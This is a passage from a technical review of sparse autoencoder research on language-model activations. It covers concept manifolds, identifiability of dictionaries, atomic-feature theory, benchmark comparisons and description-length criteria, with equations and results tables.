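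A circular arrangement also doesn't show how the model calculates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, because changing the position on the circle changes the month the model starts from, however it then adds.

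### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how dictionaries divide a wider range of concepts. They model an activation as a sum of points from different manifolds:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, such as a particular hue, and $f_i$ turns this position into a vector. If a manifold is a straight ray from zero, its term is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use this additive mixture to make their definitions exact but don't claim that language models follow it.

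A dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions needed to contain the manifold (two for a circle, which lies in a plane). The latents then work like coordinates, and none stands for a particular value. In tiling, each latent fires on only one stretch of the manifold, as in the circle example. Dilution is a mixture of capture and tiling. Several partly redundant latents fire at each point, the set of active latents changes along the manifold, and no small group covers the whole manifold.

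Their synthetic test used activations with 128 entries, each the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to fire on each input. For each manifold, they kept only as many latents as it has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold's contribution those latents reproduced. The score peaked when about four latents could fire. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, each manifold was spread over too many latents. Even at the peak, four latents could not reconstruct the activations exactly, because four of these manifolds have about ten dimensions in total on average.

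Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents. They tested nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, calendar year and the formality of a text. As latents were added to a group, the variance the group explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the concept's number of dimensions, as expected under dilution. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit and others carried information about the decade, so someone who found only one kind would have a poor idea of how the dictionary represents a year.

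The definition of capture is slightly too strict for real autoencoders, because latents can't have negative activations. Reconstructing a full circle around zero therefore takes at least three latents rather than two. But this adds only a few latents per concept, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

If single latents are fragments of a concept, a reader of the inventory has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, since two latents that capture a circle may be at right angles, and latents that tile distant parts of a manifold may also point in very different directions. They instead fit a model of which latents fire together:

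$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The value $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often the latent fires overall. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. This is the Ising model from physics. Captured manifolds should give mostly positive couplings, tiled ones mostly negative, and diluted ones a mixture. Either sign is evidence that two latents are related, so the method groups latents by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign.

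Without labels, the method found groups of latents in one of the Llama dictionaries for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. There is little evidence that the method works better than decoder directions, because the comparison used only three latents for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

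In the same study, decoder directions agreed only weakly across autoencoders, and so did latent activations on random text. But when the inputs varied in a single concept, such as the year, the way the latent activations arranged those inputs agreed strongly. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations accurately must preserve how those activations are arranged. Still, it shows that different dictionaries can preserve an input's position on a manifold even if they have no latents in common.

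For a continuous concept, the repeatable unit is therefore a group of latents, or the subspace they span, much as unstable latents from different seeds occupied similar subspaces. Two researchers with different dictionaries could agree that the model represents temperature, and on which of two inputs is warmer, without agreeing that it has a feature for "about 70 degrees". Reading a temperature from the subspace also requires labelled examples that show which positions correspond to which values.

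Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why dictionaries differ between runs. This explanation is plausible for some latents, but probably not for most of the unstable ones in GPT-2, which typically responded to word fragments rather than to parts of a continuous concept.

### When common manifolds use up the latents

Tiling could also make a dictionary less complete. A latent that divides a common manifold more finely is not available for a rare feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature, with a fixed total $N$, so as to minimise

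$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on it with $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction, it needs only one latent, and a dictionary of $N$ latents finds the $N$ most frequent features. A manifold can keep lowering its loss with more latents.

Suppose the $i$th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger gives only about five times as many features. A single manifold whose loss falls slowly can be enough to cause this. In a simulation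 by Michaud and colleagues where the most common feature was such a manifold, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Circles are unlikely to have this effect. In the table above, the error falls to a quarter each time the number of latents doubles, so $\beta$ is about 2, and additional latents soon stop being worthwhile. The risk comes from manifolds with more dimensions, which take far more latents to cover. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

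However, those spheres had a fixed radius, whereas real features vary in strength. When the researchers let strength, measured as distance from the centre, vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped at only about two latents per dimension. A likely reason is that their ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders use fixed thresholds, so the range of directions a latent covers changes with strength. For example, a latent that fires when an activation extends at least 0.9 along its direction never fires at strength 0.5, covers 26 degrees on either side at strength 1, and covers 63 degrees on either side at strength 2. TopK autoencoders rank latents against one another instead, so this result may not apply to them.

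Michaud and colleagues do not determine whether real dictionaries are in the harmful regime, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They estimate an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequency falls from common to rare latents in Gemma Scope. But the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, correspond to $1+\alpha$ in their own formula, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the problem less likely. They also looked for very fine tiling, which would produce many latents with nearly identical directions. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. This makes very fine tiling of circles unlikely, but it is little evidence against coarser tiling, since even 14 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of only 0.90 with their neighbours.

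### How many concepts are like this

Few examples are known, and researchers chose most of them because they expected continuity. Bhalla and colleagues picked concepts with an obvious scale. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly, across 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, but the only clearly interpretable cases they reported were the weekdays, months and years. They don't know whether such features are rare, have too many dimensions to recognise, or were missed by their method.

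A numerical scale also doesn't guarantee an orderly set of latents. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined the 20 Gemma Scope latents that varied most with each of several quantities. For the nesting depth of brackets in Gemma-2-2B, up to 15 of the 20 responded selectively to particular depths. Fewer did so for code indentation and table rows, and those mostly responded to the first level or row. For the size of a number, many latents were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with the number, and their responses formed no recognisable order. Anyone who treats a concept as continuous therefore has to check that the model uses values between the familiar ones, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.

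## Whether the activations determine a unique dictionary

When two dictionaries disagree, there may still be a correct one that training failed to find. But several dictionaries might also fit the activations equally well, in which case better training wouldn't produce agreement. A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it completely, except for trivial changes such as the order of the latents. Identifiability depends mainly on how many latents can be active at once, how much their directions overlap, and how freely features combine.

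### When an activation has only one sparse code

The simplest case is a dictionary that is already known. If it has more latents than the activations have dimensions, the same activation has infinitely many codes, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. Call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ latents are active. By a classical result, $k$-sparse codes are unique if the smallest linearly dependent set of decoder directions has more than $2k$ members. (A set is linearly dependent if one of its directions is a weighted sum of the others.)

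If two different $k$-sparse codes $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ give the same reconstruction, then $\mathbf{D}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}') = 0$, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the decoder directions. The codes differ in at most $2k$ latents, so the directions of those latents are linearly dependent. Two such codes therefore can't exist if every set of at most $2k$ decoder directions is linearly independent.

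Three directions in a plane can give unique or non-unique codes, depending on how many latents each code uses. Let "blue" be (1, 0), "square" be (0, 1) and the composed latent "blue square" be (0.71, 0.71). Any two of these directions are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent, so the smallest dependent set has three members. Codes that use one latent are unique because this set has more than two members. For codes that use two latents to be unique, it would need more than four. For example, the activation (2, 1) is 2 times "blue" plus 1 times "square", but it is also 1 times "blue" plus 1.41 times "blue square". Both codes use two latents and are exact, apart from rounding.

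The condition can be stricter than necessary because it allows negative feature activations, which most sparse autoencoders forbid. Three directions 120 degrees apart also lie in a plane, but each activation vector in that plane has only one non-negative two-sparse code, because it lies between only one pair of neighbouring directions.

In a space with $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness guarantee covers at most $n/2$ active latents. For GPT-2 Small that limit is 384, far more than the 42 or so latents that are active at once in a typical dictionary. But the limit is much lower if a small set of directions is dependent. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and a "blue square" that is an exact linear combination of the two, the guarantee covers only one active latent, however many dimensions there are.

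### Allowing for error

Trained directions are rarely exactly dependent, and reconstructions are never exact. The restricted isometry property is a version of the condition that allows for error. A dictionary has the property at level $\delta$, for codes with a given number of active latents, if every such code satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le \|\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

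A code and its reconstruction then have similar lengths. For two latents, $\delta$ is the absolute value of the cosine between their directions, and for larger groups it depends on all the pairwise cosines.

Suppose the property holds with $\delta$ below 1 for codes with $2k$ active latents, and that two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so

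$$\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

The codes are identical if there is no error, and can differ by up to 2.8 times the error when $\delta = 0.5$. If "blue square" tilts slightly out of the plane, so that its cosine with each of the other two is 0.68 instead of 0.71, $\delta$ is 0.96 and the codes can differ by up to about ten times the error.

Nobody can check this property directly for a real dictionary, because it has too many possible combinations of latents. Barez and colleagues also think feature directions in language models probably have to overlap a lot, because the models have a complicated structure and their features are correlated.

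### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two runs can learn the same dictionary but differ in which latents are active. It constructs a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, there is another that is equally sparse and accurate but activates different latents on some inputs.

The construction relies on two pairs of directions in the same plane, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, but it is also about 0.71 times the sum of the second. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second. The two encoders would then give different lists of active features for the same text, even with the same feature inventory.

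This theorem shows that such a dictionary exists, but not that training produces one. The rival encoder can also be more complicated than the simple encoders in common use. But Nelson and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with synthetic activations built from 4,096 known directions. They measured agreement between two codes as intersection over union, the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. For one type of autoencoder, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the overlap between codes was only 0.487. When a standard sparse-coding algorithm calculated the codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914. The low overlap therefore came mainly from the encoder, since the dictionaries were good enough to determine most of the code.

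Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both reconstruct almost every input accurately and satisfy a weaker isometry condition. This condition covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data, namely those active on either of two inputs. The differences between the autoencoders shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The data must also be varied enough that no two latents always occur together and that the strengths of active latents don't always rise and fall together. After the paper was accepted, a check of the proof with Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer, showed that the original version of this last assumption was too weak, and the researchers strengthened it.

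Current autoencoders are far too inaccurate for this guarantee to be useful. On Pythia 160M, a standard TopK autoencoder had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, which corresponds to an error of length about 0.41. Even with a known dictionary and a $\delta$ of 0.5, the inequality above would allow two codes to differ by 1.15, more than the length of the activation. The actual disagreement was smaller, about half the length of an average code, but the theory doesn't explain why.

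### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues used their analysis to modify the TopK autoencoder. Their identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) keeps the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, so one latent can fire positively or negatively to represent what often takes two latents with opposite directions in a standard dictionary. The iSAE also penalizes overlap among the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to an input. A second version, iSAE-ME, refines the code in five steps, while an ordinary encoder uses one.

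They trained each type several times on Pythia 160M and on DINOv2, an image model. Every dictionary had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. "Signed TopK" allows negative activations but has neither of the other two changes.

| Model | Type | Squared error | Cosine of matched directions | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
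| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents. The iSAE raises this to about 28 on Pythia, but its error is 8% higher than TopK's. The iSAE-ME has 11% lower error than TopK but slightly less overlap. No version beats TopK on both error and overlap on these real activations, although Nelson and colleagues describe their models as improving both reconstruction and stability. The iSAE-ME improves another measure of stability on Pythia, where the numerical difference between its codes fell from 49% to 30% of their average length.

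On Pythia, the overlap penalty lowered the score it targets from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 or so that 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score. But most of the gain in stability there came from allowing negative activations. Adding the penalty reduced the overlap of codes from 0.631 to 0.526, although the penalty did help on DINOv2.

The synthetic results were far better. When the true directions were random, the iSAE-ME had a squared error of 0.001 and an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.447 and 0.113 for TopK. But this comparison favours signed latents, because the true features had both positive and negative strengths. An ordinary TopK autoencoder would need 8,192 latents to represent them, and the one tested had only 4,096.

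Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability on real activations comes from training failing to reach the best solution. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with a method that adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether. They prove that a version of the method recovers all the true features if the activations follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed features. They also report that, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method's latents are more consistent between runs than those of competing methods. But the proof applies to a language model only if its activations have this form, which is part of what is in dispute.

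### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best current argument that canonical units exist. They make the linear representation hypothesis precise as a postulate and derive predictions from it. According to the postulate, a model represents every input $x$ exactly as

$$f(x) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{z}(x)$$

The columns of $\mathbf{A}$ are $M$ fixed directions, and $\mathbf{z}(x)$ gives the non-negative strengths of the features, at most $K$ of which are active. The directions must also satisfy the lower bound in the isometry condition for codes with up to $2K$ active features. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

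Their first theorem compares this dictionary with any rival that satisfies the same kind of isometry condition and also reconstructs every input exactly. The rival has $M'$ latents, at most $K'$ of them active. If the inputs are rich enough, three things follow:

- $K'$ can't be smaller than $K$.
- If $M'$ is smaller than $M$, then $K'$ is at least $2K$.
- If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.

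A dictionary with fewer latents than the atomic one must therefore activate at least twice as many at a time on some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that is no sparser, so the atomic dictionary is unique only among efficient ones.

"Rich enough" means that every set of $K$ features occurs on its own in some inputs, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. The coloured shapes in the earlier example did not meet this condition. Blue and square always had the same strength, so all blue squares lay on a single line. This is why nine composed latents could describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two without contradicting the theorem. If the two strengths vary independently, blue squares fill a region of a plane, and a single latent can be a useful approximation but cannot reconstruct them all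 exactly.

Real inputs can't fully satisfy this condition. A model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, and some features can't occur together. For example, no word starts with both A and B. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified them in Lean, so any problem is more likely to be in the assumptions than in the proofs.

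### What a smaller dictionary should recover

Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, and it is probably larger than any dictionary in use. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that whenever one feature is present, each of the others is absent at least a fixed share of the time, and that the strengths of active features are well spread out. It doesn't require every combination of features to occur. The dictionary must allow $K$ active latents and have a squared error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

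Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ occurs, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the frequencies of all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents then recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features meet the condition. The list should therefore keep the common features it already has and add rarer ones, instead of replacing broad latents with narrow ones.

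A third theorem extends this to parent and child features, such as "city" and "Detroit". With a large enough dictionary, separate latents fire on the right inputs for the parent and for each child, although their directions aren't unique. The rewriting that allowed a child latent to absorb its parent fails here because Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent. When it is, the rewriting would require the parent latent to have a negative activation.

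The recovery principle guarantees little. If a feature's frequency falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features sure to be recovered grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. For $\alpha = 1.5$, this number is an unknown constant times the cube root of $m$, which is 16 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 51 for one of 131,072. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the rare features together can outweigh the most common one, and the theorem may guarantee nothing until the dictionary is almost complete. Michaud and colleagues measured only slopes below 1 in Gemma Scope, though these describe latents and not true features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and believe that a stronger theorem is possible. The current theory predicts that many features will recur but does not give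 their number.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which has 3,072 entries in the first model and 4,096 in the second. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors for about 90 million texts. They increased the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

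Their first test measured how much of a smaller dictionary survives in larger ones, while stitching measures how much of a larger dictionary is new. They called a latent persistent if every larger dictionary contained a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model. When they required the activations to correlate at 0.7 or more, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones and many more narrow ones, so they weren't simply dividing everything more finely.

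The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on the full collection, on the datasets built from Wikipedia, on the other datasets, and on two random halves. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a counterpart in another of these dictionaries. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%.

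The higher figures may be partly due to shared training data. One of the random halves shares about 84% of its texts with the Wikipedia set. But the baseline used the same data and had far fewer matches, so shared data can't easily explain the whole result.

The third test used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, the researchers picked the latent that detected it best on one set of examples and calculated its F1 score on another. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This is good evidence against the view that large dictionaries must lose general concepts. Peng and colleagues also compared the two models' largest dictionaries and found about 11,000 latents, or 8%, whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

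### Why a general latent disappears and returns

The latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model shows how splitting can reverse. The table lists how often the broadest "a" latent fired on inputs with each prefix.

| Latents | Active at a time | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

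The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which fired instead of the general latent in most of its cases. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again fired in almost all of its cases, alongside the specific ones.

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call a molecular model, where a molecule is a latent that mixes several atomic features. Suppose a family of features consists of "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and the latent fires for the whole family. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so there is no latent for pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

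Having too few active latents creates the same pressure to mix features. When the researchers allowed smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that many public dictionaries are too sparse. So size alone doesn't explain why the "a" latent returns in the table, since the largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents.

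Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about dictionaries with an L1 penalty. He shows that in the best possible dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active, so the dictionary can't contain both a general latent and a specific one that turns on only alongside it. He also shows that widening a dictionary keeps refining its categories until every direction in which a data point lies has its own latent. His proof of this limit requires an unrealistic number of latents, about 500 billion for a million activations, but the refinement has no natural stopping point before then.

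The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different training objectives. Absorption lowers the loss under any L1 penalty, however small, but it doesn't lower the loss under TopK if the limit on active features leaves room for both parent and child. Peng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet split so much because their penalty was too high. Dorrell's analysis implies that a lower penalty would weaken the incentive to split but not remove it. A list that appears under one objective but not another may still be the right one, but researchers need evidence from the model itself to show that it is.

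### What persistence leaves open

These tests show that dictionaries can be much more stable than earlier work suggested, but they don't show that the persistent latents are atomic. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, a mixture can count as a match. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" was 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. It would count as a match for "ab", although by Peng and colleagues' own account it is a molecule. Two features that nearly always occur together could also share a latent in every dictionary, because the data would contain too few examples of one without the other for training to separate them.

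The molecular model can't show whether the activations determine a unique dictionary, because it treats the latents of the largest dictionary as atoms. A dictionary ten times larger might divide them again, much as a meta-SAE divided the latents of GPT-2. Most of these latents also can't be tested for persistence, because there is no larger dictionary to compare them with. The roughly 2,900 that persisted from the 4,096-entry dictionary make up about 2% of the largest one.

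About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-entry dictionary didn't persist. The theory is hard to refute because it can explain these latents as molecules or as the result of too few active latents, and it sets no minimum for how many latents should persist. The clearest evidence against it would be frequent latents that keep disappearing as the dictionary grows, even when many latents can be active and the features involved also occur separately.

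The postulate itself may also be wrong. It allows no error term, so everything in the activation must be a sum of fixed directions. It also assumes a finite list of features, and a concept that varies continuously might not fit such a list. Peng and colleagues argue that small groups of ordinary features can produce the curves and surfaces that other researchers have found, and they show such groups for dates and colours. But a dictionary could produce the same groups by splitting a continuous curve into many features, so finding them doesn't show whether the model itself uses separate features or a curve.

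Finally, an embedding represents a whole text with one vector, while an intermediate layer of a language model has a separate vector for every token. Those vectors carry partial results for later layers as well as the meaning of the text. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. Such a test should use several random seeds and keep the number of active latents fixed while the dictionary grows. If a latent persists, removing its direction in different contexts, as suggested earlier for "blue", would then give better evidence that the model treats it as one unit.

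## Choosing or building a dictionary for the purpose

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its width, L0 and architecture, even if no dictionary is uniquely correct. A wide dictionary covers rarer concepts but tends to have more absorption, and TopK reconstructs activations more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty but was less stable in one comparison. One option is to make these choices based on how the dictionary will be used.

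### What different tasks reward

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 160M for *SAEBench*. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The researchers scored them on eight measures, including recovered prediction loss, absorption and how well automatic labels predict when a latent fires.

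Several of the measures test whether latents keep concepts apart. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to recognise professions from biased examples, such as nurses who are all women. The researchers then set the latents for gender to zero and check whether the classifier does better on balanced data. In a test called RAVEL, researchers replace latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo. A dictionary does well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

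No type of dictionary was best at everything. BatchTopK recovered the most prediction loss at an L0 below 100, but most types were about equal between 100 and 500. Matryoshka dictionaries were only average on this measure, but they scored best on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, a lead they often lost above 200. ReLU dictionaries recovered the least prediction loss, but the widest ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a concept with a single latent.

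The best L0 also depended on the task. A low L0 often made latents easier to label, but RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Wider dictionaries recovered more prediction loss and had better labels, but for most dictionary types they had more absorption and were worse at removing spurious correlations. All the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text, so some of this decline could be because the widest ones were undertrained.

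These results are more useful for comparing trade-offs than for judging absolute quality. Other methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks, and the tests with known answers cover only a few concepts. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations didn't appear in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

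### Choosing by description length

A criterion that doesn't depend on the task would avoid those weights. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations most briefly at a given accuracy. They imagine sending someone the codes, along with the decoder that turns them back into approximate activations. For each active latent, the sender has to state which one it is and how strongly it fires. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length of an average code is at most about

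$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The cost of sending the decoder itself doesn't grow with the amount of data, so they leave it out.

Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, one with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 60, the other with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50. With 7 bits per strength, the narrow one needs 60 × (7 + 12) = 1,140 bits per token and the wide one needs 50 × (7 + 16) = 1,150, so the narrow one needs fewer bits even though the wide one is sparser. With 10 bits per strength, the totals are 1,320 and 1,300, so the wide one needs fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the lowest precision that keeps the reconstruction accurate enough.

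Unlike sparsity, description length doesn't reward ever wider dictionaries. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 entries of the activation directly. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1 but needs about 2,006 bits by the same formula, so the sparsest dictionary doesn't give the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, which doesn't follow from the formula.

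In a test on images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description, among those with the same error, had latents for pen strokes. Sparser, wider dictionaries had latents for nearly whole digits, while denser, narrower ones had latents for small spots. This is encouraging, but strokes are an obvious level between spots and whole digits, and text may have no equivalent.

The criterion can also discourage composed latents. If a latent fires with probability $p$, stating whether it fires takes at least this many bits on average:

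$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose two features each occur independently in 10% of inputs. Two latents then need 0.938 bits in total. Adding a third latent for the combination, which fires in place of the other two, raises the total to 0.954 bits even though it lowers the L0. If the features occur together in 5% of inputs instead of 1%, the third latent reduces the total to 0.859 bits. A latent for a combination is therefore worth having only if the combination is common enough.

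### Where the choice goes

Description length alone doesn't determine how much detail a dictionary should have, because someone still has to decide how accurate it must be. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained show this. The bit counts in the table assume 7 bits per activation strength.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
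| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |

If the largest acceptable error is 2, the best of these dictionaries has 3,072 latents. The best has 12,288 if the limit is 1.5, and 49,152 if it is 1.25. A full comparison would also vary the L0 at each width, but researchers would still have to choose the error limit, and those who care about rare facts have reason to set it low.

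The coding scheme matters as well. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal, and a fifth of those mention a bird. One dictionary has latents for "bird" and "other animal", which never fire together. The other has latents for "animal" and "bird", and both fire when an input mentions a bird.

| Latents | L0 | Bits, each latent coded separately | Bits, best joint code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.10 | 0.544 | 0.541 |
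| "Animal" and "bird" | 0.12 | 0.610 | 0.541 |

If the sender codes each latent separately, the dictionary without a general animal latent needs fewer bits. If the sender states whether there is an animal and mentions birds only if there is, the dictionary with that latent needs 0.541 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues take this as an argument for hierarchical dictionaries, but the dictionary without a general animal latent also needs 0.541 bits if the code uses the fact that "bird" and "other animal" never fire together. The two dictionaries carry the same information, so the best possible scheme needs the same number of bits for both.

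Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the coding scheme so that people can understand each latent, or each small tree of latents, without checking all the others. That is a sensible requirement for a readable list, but it concerns the reader and not the language model. The criterion makes the choices explicit and rules out some bad dictionaries, but we can't use it to show that the model has a unit for animals in general.

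### Keeping several levels of detail

A Matryoshka dictionary avoids having to choose between the general latent and the specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues train its nested dictionaries together by adding up their reconstruction errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of chosen sizes, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

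For Gemma-2-2B they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

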